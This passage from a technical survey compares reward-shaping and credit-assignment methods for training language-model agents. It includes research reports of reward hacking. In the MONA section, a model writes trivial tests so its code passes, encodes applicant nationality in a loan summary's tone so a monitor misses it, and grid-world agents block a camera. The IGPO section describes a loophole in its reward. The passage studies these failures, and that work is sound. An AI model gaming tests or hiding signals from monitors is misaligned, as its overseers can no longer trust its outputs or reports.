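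The loss contains only total rewards, with no labels for individual steps, so training has to infer which step deserved credit by comparing attempts. Suppose two attempts open with an identical query, and one then gives the right answer while the other misreads the passage. The query's reward appears in both totals and cancels, so training adjusts only the two answers, as it should. If the queries are worded differently, their rewards don't cancel exactly, and training lowers the probability of the failed attempt's query along with that of its wrong answer. The second model then has the same credit assignment problem as GRPO and must average the errors out over many pairs.

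iStar needs no extra attempts, and the agent's own sampling takes up most of the training time anyway. It does need memory for another model. An all-fail group contributes no pairs when success is all or nothing, although a model trained on other tasks can still score the steps in that group.

iStar adds its step advantages to the usual trajectory-level ones. With a seven-billion-parameter model, this raised WebShop success from 77.4% to 86.5% over RLOO, a relative of GRPO that compares each attempt with the mean of the others. In VisualSokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, a vision model of the same size rose from 86.3% to 91.7%. GiGPO reached 84.1% and 85.9%. These are averages over three seeds, and GiGPO's WebShop results varied by 3.9 points either way, so the WebShop lead over GiGPO may be noise.

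The gains were smaller on SOTOPIA, a simulation of social conversations in which GPT-4o rates how far the agent achieved its goal from 0 to 10. The paper reports improvements of 14% and 48% in hard scenarios, but the ratings rose from 7.92 to 8.06 when the agent talked to a copy of itself and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o, or relative gains of about 2% and 7%.

An ablation on VisualSokoban compares iStar's learned rewards with the environment's own rule-based step penalties. The penalties raised success from 85.9% to 87.5%, while iStar's rewards raised it to 93.0%. Giving every token its own implicit reward resulted in 89.1% success. These runs used one seed.

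*Online Process Reward Learning for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the paper, called the method OPRL and presented a theorem that its rewards are potential-based and therefore leave the best behaviour unchanged. The proof assumes that the second model has reached the best possible solution to its training problem, and it applies to the sum of rewards over a whole attempt. Training, however, rescales each step's reward against the group and gives a step no credit for later steps' implicit rewards. The main text of the 2026 version omits the theorem and claims only that the preference training is equivalent to learning a step-wise reward function.

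### Information gain

When a task has a reference answer, the model's own probabilities can measure how much closer a step brought it. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, or IGPO, insert the reference answer after each step and compute how likely the model would have been to write it. For an answer with $L$ tokens, they take the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

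$$p_t = \exp\left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid \text{attempt up to step } t,\; y_{<j})\right), \qquad r_t = p_t - p_{t-1}$$

Suppose the answer has two tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.04 and 0.25 before a search and 0.5 and 0.98 after it. Then $p$ rises from √(0.04 × 0.25) = 0.1 to √(0.5 × 0.98) = 0.7, so the search receives a reward of 0.6. The final answer still receives an outcome reward, which here measures its word overlap with the reference answer.

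According to Wang, Wang and colleagues, the later ICLR version of IGPO uses gains in log-likelihood instead of gains in probability. This matters most on hard questions. A search that raises $p$ from 0.001 to 0.01 gets a reward of 0.009 on the probability scale but 2.3 on the log scale. Raising $p$ from 0.1 to 0.7 gets 1.9 on the log scale.

Scoring the answer takes one more pass through the model and no new sampling, so it adds less than 0.02% to training step time. With matched settings on seven question-answering datasets, IGPO's word-overlap score averaged 60.2 with a seven-billion-parameter model, compared with 51.9 for GRPO. With a three-billion-parameter model, the averages were 48.9 and 32.3. Training on information gain alone scored 53.5 with the larger model and 34.6 with the smaller one, so much of the improvement came from combining it with the outcome reward.

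The same paper lists GiGPO at 47.2, a figure copied from earlier work. *TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same seven GiGPO scores as exact-match rates, a stricter measure, so the 13-point gap between IGPO and GiGPO is probably between scores on two different measures. When *TRCA* compared both methods by exact match, IGPO scored lower than GiGPO, at 37.2% against 42.1% for the smaller model and 46.7% against 47.2% for the larger.

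Wang, Dai and colleagues argue that information gain resists reward hacking because training on it alone didn't collapse. That is weak evidence, and the reward has a loophole because the model scores the answer based on everything in the attempt, including its own reasoning. If it writes "the architect probably died in 2008" before searching, the likelihood of "2008" rises whatever the search returns. A policy could learn to list likely answers in its reasoning and get rewards for searches that found nothing.

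Wang, Wang and colleagues close this loophole with evidence-based credit assignment (ECA). ECA gives a frozen copy of the current policy only the question and the deduplicated documents retrieved so far, then measures the average log-likelihood that the copy assigns to the reference answer. A search can change this score only by retrieving new documents, and rewording a thought has no effect on it.

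ECA-Step and ECA-Horizon add up the changes in different ways. Suppose three searches change the score by +4, −3 and 0. ECA-Step limits each change to the range from −2 to 2 before adding them, so the first search gets a credit of 2 − 2 + 0 = 0. ECA-Horizon adds the original changes, which gives the first search a credit of 4 − 3 + 0 = +1, and then rescales the result. Under either version, a search that returns only documents the agent has already seen cannot receive positive credit, even if the next search succeeds.

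On seven question-answering datasets, ECA-Horizon raised average exact match from GRPO's 37.2% to 38.2% with a three-billion-parameter model and from 37.8% to 42.6% with a seven-billion-parameter one. RLOO reached 40.6% with the larger model using outcome rewards alone, so a different baseline achieved more than half of the larger model's gain. The smaller model repeated a search query in 24.8% of attempts when trained with ECA-Horizon, compared with 42.4% when trained with GRPO.

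ECA-Horizon gave a nonzero step signal in 97.8% of all-fail groups when training the smaller model. A signal isn't necessarily useful, though. When the researchers applied ECA-Step's credit only to the query, not the reasoning before it, 98.0% of all-fail groups still had a signal, but accuracy fell to 35.3%, below plain GRPO.

Like the rule-based check, ECA can fail to reward a useful search whose benefit depends on a later one. For example, a passage that names Utzon may not make "2008" any more likely until a second search finds the date. Adding up later gains helps by giving the first search credit for the second one's success, but if the agent never makes the second search, the first receives no reward.

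Other papers vary what the likelihood measures. *CIGPO* (2026) applies information gain to choosing which blocks of local documents to read. *TIPS* (Xie and colleagues, 2026) treats such gains as potential-based shaping and reports exact match 11.8% above PPO with a seven-billion-parameter model. For tasks in which a user's request is vague and the agent must ask questions, *InfoPO* credits steps whose feedback measurably changes what the agent does next. These steps don't necessarily help, since misleading feedback changes behaviour too.

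### Rubrics for changes of state

Household and shopping tasks may have no short answer that a step could make more likely, but the environment visibly changes. TRCA, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, scores those changes against checklists. A language model writes the checklists once for each type of task, before training, and no judge model runs during training. Evidence items cover useful discoveries, such as finding a mug. Execution items cover completed parts of the task, such as heating the mug. Invalidity items give negative rewards for actions that the environment can't carry out.

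TRCA mixes two rewards. The foundational reward $r^F$ counts every item that a step satisfies. The breakthrough reward $r^B$ counts only evidence and execution items that no earlier step in the attempt had satisfied:

$$r_t = (1-\lambda)\, r_t^F + \lambda\, r_t^B$$

with $\lambda = 0.8$ in most experiments. Suppose picking up the mug is worth 0.5. The first time, both rewards are 0.5 and so is the mixture. If the agent puts the mug down and picks it up again, the breakthrough reward is zero but the foundational reward is still 0.5, so the repetition earns 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 would stop this, but it would also remove the penalty for invalid actions, and in ALFWorld it lowered success from 92.0% to 88.3%.

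The argument for TRCA is that failed attempts contain a lot of usable material. At the start of training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model failed 96.5% of its attempts, and 85.6% of groups had no successful attempt. Human annotators and a language model judge found useful signals in 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts. In ALFWorld, Cheng and colleagues counted only 22% of steps as making progress. The TRCA figure is presumably much higher because its looser standard also accepts actions that are merely valid.

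After training, the same small model succeeded in 92.0% of ALFWorld tasks and 78.4% of WebShop tasks, compared with 77.9% and 71.4% for GRPO. GraphGPO, proposed by Cheng and colleagues, reached 91.7% and 75.5% without any checklist, so the ALFWorld results are nearly equal. With a seven-billion-parameter model, TRCA reached 83.8% on WebShop, compared with 75.0% for GRPO and 72.8% for GiGPO. Liu and colleagues had measured GiGPO at 84.1% on the same benchmark with the same base model. This 11-point difference for one method is larger than most of the gains these papers report, so rankings across papers are unreliable.

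A checklist also fixes in advance what counts as progress, so an agent that finds a valid route the checklist's author didn't foresee gets no reward for it until the end of the task.

### Approval without credit from later steps

All the training methods above credit a step for later success, at least through the outcome reward. *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), removes that link. An overseer judges how useful each action looks for the rest of the task, and training maximises only the immediate reward plus this approval, which amounts to setting the discount $\gamma$ to 0 in the return. The agent can still act with foresight, but that foresight has to come from the overseer.

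Cutting the credit horizon prevents multi-step reward hacking, in which an early step sets up an undeserved reward for a later one. In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The first step's reward depended on whether the tests were valid and correct, not on how well they covered the problem. For example, thorough tests and trivial tests might both earn 0.9, and the code might then pass half of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning would add the two steps' rewards, giving thorough tests a return of 1.4 and trivial tests 1.9, so the model would learn to write trivial tests. MONA would count only the first step's reward, which is 0.9 either way, so trivial tests would have no advantage.

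That is roughly what happened over ten training runs for each method. Ordinary training produced simple tests, high measured rewards and code that did badly on held-out tests. Farquhar and colleagues found that models trained with MONA on the same reward signals earned lower measured rewards but wrote better code.

A second experiment had the model summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decide from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the summary, such as by describing identical finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that checked for mentions of nationality almost never detected this. Under MONA,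 the model scored about as well as is possible without knowing nationality, and swapping the nationality label made no difference to its performance. In a third experiment, a simple grid world, agents with a long enough horizon learned to block a camera so that they could score twice, but the MONA agent didn't.

MONA's protection against reward hacking depends on where approval comes from. When the researchers replaced the overseer's judgment in the loan task with the result of letting a frozen model finish the episode, the agent learned to pass nationality to the frozen model, and the hacking returned. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require that approval not depend on the observed consequences of an action. This excludes process reward models trained on continuations and, by the same logic, rubrics for changes of state and information gain from retrieved documents, because all three get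 their accuracy from observing what happens after an action.

An agent trained with MONA can't learn good strategies that its overseer doesn't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a blunder. In the grid world, the agent also needed a longer credit horizon to finish the task at all when the overseer's approval was noisier. MONA also doesn't stop hacks that take a single step, such as code that hard-codes the expected outputs. For these reasons, Farquhar and colleagues recommended against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, for which they thought monitoring was enough. They presented it as preparation for agents whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

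## How does an intermediate reward change the advantages of successful and failed attempts?

According to *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, training with several rewards usually adds them up for each attempt and then normalises the totals as GRPO does. With this method, an intermediate reward earned at one step raises the total for the whole attempt. It also shifts the group's mean and standard deviation, which changes the advantages of the other attempts.

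### A bonus in the four-attempt group

The four attempts at the opera-house question had outcome rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. Suppose an attempt earns a bonus of 0.5 if its search finds a useful passage. Attempts 1 and 3 had good queries, so one success and one failure earn the bonus. The total rewards have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.56.

| Attempt | Outcome reward | Bonus | Total | Advantage without the bonus | Advantage with the bonus |
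|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: good query, right answer | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | +1 | +1.34 |
| 2: poor query, right answer from memory | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | +1 | +0.45 |
| 3: good query, wrong answer | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.45 |
| 4: poor query, wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1.34 |

Attempt 2's positive advantage and attempt 3's negative advantage both shrink by more than half, although attempt 2 itself has not changed.

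On average, the bonus favors good queries, as the developer wanted. Without it, good queries got +1 in one attempt and −1 in the other, so they averaged zero. With it, good queries average +0.45 and poor ones −0.45. Right answers average +0.89 and wrong ones −0.89, so the outcome remains the stronger signal. But all the tokens in an attempt share one advantage, so the poor query in attempt 2 reduces the encouragement for the right answer that follows, and the good query in attempt 3 reduces the discouragement for the misreading.

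For a bonus of size $b$ earned in this pattern, the four advantages are

$$\frac{\pm 1 \pm b}{\sqrt{1+b^2}}$$

where the sign of the 1 is positive for a success and the sign of $b$ is positive for an attempt that earned the bonus.

| Total bonus | Success with bonus | Success without | Failure with bonus | Failure without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +1.05 | +0.95 | −0.95 | −1.05 |
| 0.5 | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
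| 1 | +1.41 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |
| 1.5 | +1.39 | −0.28 | +0.28 | −1.39 |

It also matters which attempts earn the bonus. If both successes earn 0.5 and neither failure does, the totals are 1.5, 1.5, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as without a bonus. If both failures earn it and neither success does, the totals are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and the advantages are again +1, +1, −1 and −1. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the bonus's effect on the advantages in both cases. Subtracting only the mean would give ±0.75 in the first group and ±0.25 in the second.

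Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, trace this to the variance of a sum. For an outcome reward $R$ and a bonus $B$,

$$\mathrm{Var}(R+B) = \mathrm{Var}(R) + \mathrm{Var}(B) + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(R,B)$$

If successful attempts tend to earn the bonus, the covariance is positive, so the standard deviation grows and a given lead over the mean produces a smaller advantage. If failed attempts tend to earn it, the standard deviation falls and the same lead produces a larger advantage.

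### When a failure outscores a success

Bonuses add up over a long attempt. Suppose each useful search earns 0.5, and attempts 1 and 3 each make three useful searches. Attempt 3 then totals 1.5 with a wrong answer, while attempt 2 totals 1 with a right one. The last row of the table above gives the resulting advantages. Training makes attempt 2 less likely and attempt 3 more likely, even though attempt 2 succeeded and attempt 3 failed.

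Keeping the largest possible total bonus below the outcome reward prevents this reversal. The coding experiments by Hu and colleagues avoided it with larger bonuses, because a program had to earn some of them to pass its tests. A program could earn 0.05 each for correct formatting, valid syntax and successful compilation, 0.25 for running without an error, and up to 0.30 for resembling the reference solution. A program that failed its tests could therefore earn at most 0.70, while one that passed earned at least 0.95. That minimum includes 0.60 for passing and 0.35 for valid syntax, compiling and running without an error.

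A failure can also get a positive advantage while ranking below every success. Suppose one attempt succeeds without the bonus and three fail, one of them with the bonus. The totals are 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.375, so the failure with the bonus gets an advantage of +0.30. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CoRPO*, argue that a failed attempt should never get a positive advantage. Their method replaces the group mean with a baseline that can't fall below a threshold for correctness:

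$$b = \max\left(R_{\text{min correct}},\ \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)\right)$$

With a threshold of 1 and no division by the standard deviation, the four attempts have advantages of 0, −0.5, −1 and −1. Training discourages the failed attempt with the bonus less than the other two failures, but still discourages it. The successful attempt has an advantage of 0, so training on this group discourages the failures without reinforcing the success.

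Garg and colleagues tested the method on eight-billion-parameter models trained to judge candidate solutions. CoRPO models trained on code judged mathematics better than GRPO models did with the same training, and CoRPO also did better when models were trained on mathematics and judged code. These models gave each judgment in one response. The argument for punishing every failed attempt is weaker for agents, because doing so also punishes the good steps in those attempts.

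*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that process reward models can give high scores to fluent but wrong solutions. It normalises the outcome reward alone, compares each attempt's process score only with those of attempts that had the same outcome, and adds the two results. If failed attempts generally sound more fluent than successful ones, the comparison removes that difference, so process scores can't narrow the average gap between successes and failures.

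### Groups in which every attempt fails

Suppose all four attempts fail and two of them earn a bonus of 0.5. The totals are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.25, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the bonus is 0.05, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.025, but the advantages are the same because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the bonus.

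In a group with mixed outcomes, a bonus of 0.05 moves the advantages only from ±1 to ±1.05 and ±0.95. Choosing a small bonus therefore keeps it from competing with the outcome reward only when some attempts in the group succeed, which happened in only about one group in seven early in the TRCA experiments. If attempts in the other groups receive different bonuses, those differences alone determine the advantages, and a bonus of 0.05 produces advantages as large as those the outcome reward produces in a mixed group.

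Some researchers want this effect because a group in which every attempt fails otherwise provides no learning signal. *SCOPE-RL* (2026), which rewards partial progress through a solution, presents it as a benefit that attempts with the same outcome get non-zero advantages when their early parts differ. The signal is useful if the steps that earn the bonus also make success more likely. As successes appear, groups become mixed and the outcome reward becomes the main influence on the advantages. Otherwise, every attempt keeps failing and the bonus alone determines the advantages.

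Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, states the cancellation as a proposition. Let every attempt in a group fail and receive the same task reward $C$. Attempt $i$ has a shaping score $s_i$, which counts with a coefficient $\lambda$, and a total penalty $p_i$ for actions that the environment can't carry out. Its total reward is $R_i = C + \lambda s_i - p_i$, so

$$\hat A_i = \frac{\lambda(s_i - \bar s) - (p_i - \bar p)}{\sigma_{\lambda s - p} + \epsilon} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{s_i - \bar s}{\sigma_s} \quad\text{when } \lambda\sigma_s \gg \max(\sigma_p, \epsilon)$$

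Here $\bar s$ and $\bar p$ are group means, each $\sigma$ is a group standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant ($10^{-6}$ in Wang's runs) that prevents division by zero. The coefficient $\lambda$ does not appear in the limit.

The condition on the right means that the shaping rewards must differ between attempts by much more than the penalties do. If the penalties differ by much more, the advantages depend on them alone, and $\lambda$ again drops out. $\lambda$ matters only when the two spreads are similar. For example, with bonuses of 0.05 and penalties of 0.1, cutting the bonuses to 0.005 would make the advantages depend almost entirely on the penalties. If every attempt has the same shaping score, shaping has no effect on the advantages.

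### An agent rewarded for predicting what it will see

Wang's study lists 74 training runs, mostly in ALFWorld and WebShop, with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Wang recorded each prediction about a run's outcome in a public file before that run finished. Most runs lasted 150 updates, with eight tasks per update and four attempts per task, which is about a quarter of the usual amount of training for ALFWorld.

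At each step, the agent predicted features of its next observation, such as its location and whether it would see any objects. A program scored each prediction from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the actual observation. The agent earned 0.1 times the change in this score since the previous step, and 10 for completing a household task. Because rises and falls in the score cancel, the prediction rewards for a whole attempt always totaled between -0.1 and 0.1.

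With ordinary GRPO normalisation and no countermeasure, all eleven runs that kept this reward throughout collapsed. This count excludes a synthetic environment in which the smallest model rarely succeeded. In ALFWorld, success fell to zero after 30 updates for the smallest model, 85 for the middle one and 65 for the largest. By the end, predictions were always right, but attempts ran to the 50-step limit without finishing the task.

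The agents had learned to stay where nothing surprising happened. When Wang replayed a collapsed 1.7-billion-parameter model, it visited 1.25 locations per attempt, compared with 4.6 for a healthy model of the same size. It repeated its previous action 93% of the time, compared with 21% for the healthy model. Only 0.5% of its actions were invalid, compared with 17.3%, so a developer who tracked only invalid actions would have seen an improvement.

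The collapse was self-reinforcing. As the agent explored less, it succeeded less often, so more groups became all-fail and the prediction reward had more influence on training. In the two runs where Wang measured the share of all-fail groups, it rose to 100% and stayed there.

Lowering the coefficient didn't help. Wang tried 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 with the four-billion-parameter model, and the largest advantages in all-fail groups were about ±7.3, ±9.1 and ±7.2. All three runs collapsed, with final success rates of 1%, 0% and 1%. Removing the division by the standard deviation did help, as shown by a final test of each model on 140 household tasks:

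| Training method (four billion parameters, one seed) | Prediction reward | Success |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | No | 42.9% |
| GRPO | Yes | 0.7% |
| GRPO with all-fail groups dropped | Yes | 40.7% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | Yes | 52.9% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | No | 57.9% |

The second and fourth rows differ only in the division, so the division was necessary for the collapse in this setting. The last two rows show that the prediction reward didn't help even when it was harmless, although with 140 tasks the 5-point difference between them could be chance. When Wang removed the division only after a run had collapsed, success stayed at zero for the next 50 updates, presumably because there were no successes left to learn from.

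In WebShop, the prediction reward cut success from 60.4% to 1.0% in a small shop and from 29.2% to 0.5% in a large one. Removing the division restored success to 59.4% in the small shop. WebShop gives partial scores for near misses, so strict all-fail groups don't form there. According to Wang, the prediction rewards can still vary more than the task scores, and division then amplifies them in the same way. Tracking the share of all-fail groups can therefore miss some cases of this problem.

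### Why pooling over steps makes the advantages larger

Advantages of ±7 are impossible in a group of four attempts normalised by their totals. The largest advantage occurs when one attempt's total differs from three identical totals, and it is at most 1.5 in magnitude if the standard deviation divides by $n-1$, as in Wang's calculation. With the same divisor, the limit for $n$ attempts is $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$.

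Wang's software treated each step as a separate sample and computed the mean and standard deviation over all the steps in a group. Four attempts of 50 steps make a pool of 200, which raises the largest possible advantage to about 14. Suppose one step in the pool earns 0.1 and the other 199 earn nothing. The mean is 0.0005 and the standard deviation is 0.0071, so that step gets an advantage of 0.0995/0.0071, or about 14, and each of the others gets about −0.07. These advantages would be the same if the step had earned 0.01.

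Pooling over steps can also turn small rewards into large advantages when the rewards cancel out over an attempt. Suppose the agent's predictions alternate between right and wrong, so its rewards alternate between +0.1 and −0.1. Over an even number of steps, these rewards add up to zero, so normalising totals would not amplify them. But the standard deviation over steps is 0.1, so every step gets an advantage of about +1 or −1.

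### Noise and false labels

Wang ran two kinds of control to test how much the content of the predictions mattered. One replaced the prediction reward with random rewards that varied by the same amount. Success at the end of training averaged 23.4%, compared with 49.5% for GRPO without any such reward, but it never fell permanently to zero. Amplified noise was therefore enough to reduce success, while total collapse seems to require a reward that the agent can learn to collect.

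The other control left the reward unchanged and taught prediction by supervised learning, training the model on the correct description of the next observation after each update. It averaged 59.5% on the 140 tasks over three seeds, compared with 44.1% for plain GRPO. Wang then replaced the correct descriptions with placebos. With the first seed, the model scored 68.6% with correct descriptions, 81.4% with descriptions shuffled between steps, 87.1% with random words in the same format, and 67.9% with random words without the format. Evidently, the gain did not come from learning to predict the environment. Wang suggests that the extra supervised training acts as a regulariser, since doubling the number of ordinary updates brought almost no gain.

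This recipe isn't reliable at every model size. With the eight-billion-parameter model, training on correct descriptions ended with a success rate of 0% for two seeds and 85.0% for the third. These runs didn't use the prediction reward, so amplified shaping can't explain the two collapses.

Most of the comparisons rest on one seed, one family of models and one kind of prediction. The reward is also unusually bad, since an agent can earn the most of it by doing nothing useful. A bonus for finding relevant documents may be amplified just as much in a group where every attempt fails, and still lead the agent towards the answer.

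### A penalty for long answers

Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, found the same amplification in models that answer mathematics questions in one response. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a penalty that grew with length up to a limit of 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. When every answer in a group was wrong, the shortest therefore scored highest.

DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, drops groups in which every attempt has the same outcome. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, describe this as skipping groups whose standard deviation is zero. With a length penalty, the total rewards in an all-fail group usually differ, so a filter based on total rewards keeps the group.

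A 1.5-billion-parameter model began with an accuracy of about 71.5% on GSM8K. After 40 updates with the penalty limited to 0.3, it had reached the following accuracies under GRPO and under Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the standard deviation:

| Groups dropped | GRPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 71.8% |
| Those with equal totals | 4.0% | 74.7% |
| Those with equal outcomes | 75.4% | 73.8% |

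Each GRPO figure is an average of four runs, while each Dr. GRPO figure comes from a single run. Yu's arithmetic explains the difference between the columns. In an all-fail group whose rewards run from −0.30 to −0.05, dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of about ±1.4. Without the division, they are about ±0.12, compared with about ±0.7 in a mixed group, so the outcome reward has roughly six times the influence of the penalty.

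As in Wang's sweep, changing the coefficient didn't prevent collapse. Without filtering, GRPO ended at 5.5% accuracy with a penalty limit of 0.1. With a limit of 0.5, it ended at 0%, and the average response was one token long. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on MATH also fell to 0% under GRPO without filtering, but reached 67.5% under Dr. GRPO.

Two other shaping rewards did not cause this harm. Accuracy under unfiltered GRPO after 40 updates was 73.6% when Yu reversed the penalty so that the longest wrong answer scored best, and 74.5% when the reward favoured wrong answers in the correct format. These were single short runs, but they fit the idea that amplification does most harm when the easiest way to earn the reward also leaves the model unable to answer. A model can lengthen its responses and still give the right answer, which it usually can't do in one token.

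Gwak and Ritter (2026) encountered a milder form of the cancellation in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*. They trained a small model on 30 competition problems without reference answers, treating the most common answer as correct. Responses earned +1 for agreeing with that answer and −1 for disagreeing. A preference among the agreeing responses added or subtracted at most 0.05, so every agreeing response still scored higher than every disagreeing one. When all the responses agreed, however, the preference's coefficient roughly cancelled. After only two passes over the problems, the model trained with their best-performing preference averaged 2.08 points higher across four benchmarks than the model trained without one.

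### Normalising each reward separately

Adding rewards before normalisation also discards information about how an attempt earned its total. Liu and colleagues give an example with two attempts and two rewards, each either 0 or 1. When one attempt earns neither reward, the totals are 0 and 1 if the other attempt earns one reward, and 0 and 2 if it earns both. GRPO gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 in both cases (or ±1 if the standard deviation divides by $G$), so earning two rewards counts no more than earning one.

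Their method, group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation, or GDPO, normalises each reward over the group by itself. It then adds the results, with a weight $w_k$ for each reward $k$, and rescales the sums over the whole batch:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \mathrm{mean}(r_k)}{\mathrm{std}(r_k)}, \qquad \hat A_i = \frac{A_i - \mathrm{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\mathrm{std}_{\text{batch}}(A)}$$

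Before the batch rescaling, an attempt gets an advantage of +0.71 if it earns one more reward than the other attempt, and +1.41 if it earns both rewards and the other earns neither.

*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), a study of image captioning, extends the argument to rewards that can take any value. If the other attempts in a group stay fixed, GRPO gives an attempt the same advantage for every combination of rewards with the same total. Normalising the rewards separately usually gives these combinations different advantages. It is less clear that their advantages should differ, because two attempts with equal totals are equally good if the developer wants to maximise the total.

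Liu and colleagues also overstate what their method can distinguish. They claim that three attempts with rewards of 1, 1, 0 on one measure and 0, 0, 1 on the other would get non-zero advantages. But with equal weights, the two normalised rewards are opposites, so they add up to zero for every attempt.

In the four-attempt group, dividing the bonus of 0.5 by its own standard deviation makes it as large as the outcome reward. The normalised outcome rewards are +1, +1, −1 and −1, and the normalised bonuses are +1, −1, +1 and −1. With equal weights, they add up to +2, 0, 0 and −2, so the success without a useful search gets the same advantage as the failure with one. To keep the bonus small, the developer has to give it a weight of 0.5 after normalisation, which makes the advantages +1.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −1.5.

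Small weights also work in groups where every attempt fails. With a weight of 0.05, half the attempts get +0.05 and half get −0.05. Batch rescaling keeps these values small as long as other groups in the batch have mixed outcomes. If every attempt in the batch fails, the rescaling scales them up to about ±1.

In the tool-calling experiments, Liu and colleagues trained models on 4,000 examples. Correct formatting earned 0 or 1, and the match between the model's tool calls and the reference calls earned between −3 and 3. Each question had four attempts, and the results on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a test of tool calling, are averages of five runs:

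| Model and method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5 billion, GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5 billion, GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion, GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3 billion, GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO did better on both measures at both model sizes, but the gains were small with the larger model. On the leaderboard's multi-step tasks, no trained model exceeded 5%, so these results provide little evidence about long tasks.

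Other groups have found similar gains or none. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) reports that GDPO raised accuracy on questions about images by an average of 2% over GRPO. In Hu and colleagues' coding experiments, with seven rewards and four benchmarks, the average pass rates of GDPO and GRPO differed by no more than 0.2 points for three smaller model sizes. For the largest model, with seven billion parameters, GDPO reached 48.9% and GRPO 47.3%.

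CorrGRPO, proposed by Hu and colleagues, reached 51.5% with the same model and also led at the other sizes. It still adds the rewards together, but divides by the square root of the sum of their correlations instead of their covariances. In the four-attempt group, the outcome and the bonus are uncorrelated, so the sum is 1 + 1 and the divisor is √2 whatever the size of the bonus. In an all-fail group, only the bonus varies, so the divisor is 1 and the coefficient keeps its effect, with advantages of ±0.25 for a bonus of 0.5 and ±0.025 for a bonus of 0.05. But if both failures and neither success earn the bonus, the correlation is −1 and the sum is zero. The divisor is then only a tiny constant, and the advantages become very large unless the code limits them.

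### Is removing the standard deviation enough?

Wang found that removing the division by the standard deviation worked best and that separate normalisation worked poorly, whereas Liu and colleagues found the reverse. Wang's version of separate normalisation limited the contribution of the prediction reward to $\lambda$. It prevented collapse, but the two runs reached 27.9% and 32.1% on the 140 household tasks, compared with 42.9% and 40.7% for GRPO without the prediction reward. In Liu and colleagues' tool-calling experiments, GRPO without the standard deviation never learned the required format, while GDPO usually did.

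The same arithmetic can produce both results. Suppose four tool calls in a group are equally correct, but only two have the right format. The format advantages are ±1 with division by the group's standard deviation and ±0.5 without it. In another group of four, all the calls have the same format, but two earn 3 for correctness and two earn −3. The correctness advantages are ±1 with the division and ±3 without it. Removing the division therefore makes the format signal six times weaker relative to the correctness signal. This is probably at least part of why the model stopped learning the format, although Liu and colleagues describe the failure only as instability.

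In Wang's experiments, weakening the weak signal was an improvement because that signal, the prediction reward, was useless for the task. Separate normalisation kept scaling differences in prediction reward up to a fixed size, even as they shrank. The size of the signal alone doesn't explain the harm. Without division by the standard deviation, the prediction reward contributed advantages of up to about 0.098 and did no harm, while under separate normalisation it contributed between 0.066 and 0.077 and success fell.

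The settings also differ in other ways. Wang's agents acted for up to 50 steps and usually received no reward until the end, and the software pooled rewards over steps. The tool-calling models wrote one response and received partial credit for nearly correct calls, so the outcome signal was rarely absent. Wang measured only task success, whereas correct formatting was one of the two results Liu and colleagues wanted.

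Changing the weight of a reward instead of the normalisation had little effect in another of Liu and colleagues' experiments. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens, with one reward for the right answer and one for staying within the limit. Cutting the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often responses on AIME, a competition benchmark, exceeded the limit. The share of responses over the limit clearly rose only at a weight of 0.25. Under GRPO, this may be partly because the weight cancels out in groups with equal outcomes. That can't be the whole reason, because GDPO applies its weights after normalising each reward and showed the same pattern. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that the model learned to stay under the limit at weights of 0.5 or more because doing so was much easier than solving the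 problem.

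## When does shaping leave the best behaviour unchanged?

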